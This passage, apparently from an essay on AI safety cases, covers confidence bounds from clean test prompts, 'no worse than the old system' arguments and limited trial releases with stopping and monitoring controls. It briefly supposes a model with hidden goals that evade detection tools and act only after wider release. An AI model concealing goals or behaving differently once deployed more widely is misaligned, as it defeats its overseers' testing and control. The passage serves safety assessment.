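Another option is to claim less. After 520 clean prompts, Kaur would let a developer say with 95% confidence that the harm rate on prompts of that kind is below about one in 174, but not that the model is safe. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a common fallback when there is no ground truth, which is to argue that a new system is no worse than the one it replaces. This can be useful when both systems make visible mistakes. It is much weaker for hidden goals, because a tool that can't detect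 them will find the new model no worse than the old one even if it is worse. The old system may also never have had a proper safety assessment.

The developer can also change the decision. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* found in its trials that people who can't understand one part of a decision well enough can sometimes solve the problem by changing another part, such as the system or the decision itself. Suppose the executive replaces the worldwide release with a trial for a few hundred users, on the company's own computers, without access to anything critical. If that cuts *L* from 1,000 times *D* to 20 times *D*, a 2.2% chance of a flaw is low enough to go ahead.

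For this to work, the trial must limit the harm. The company must be able to stop the model quickly and notice trouble without relying on the same tool. A successful trial would be evidence about flaws that show up on a small scale. It would be much weaker evidence about a goal that the model could pursue only after a wider release, so each expansion would need a new decision with its own *L*. If the company can't make a step small or reversible enough for the evidence it has, the executive should still hold the model back under the threshold formula.
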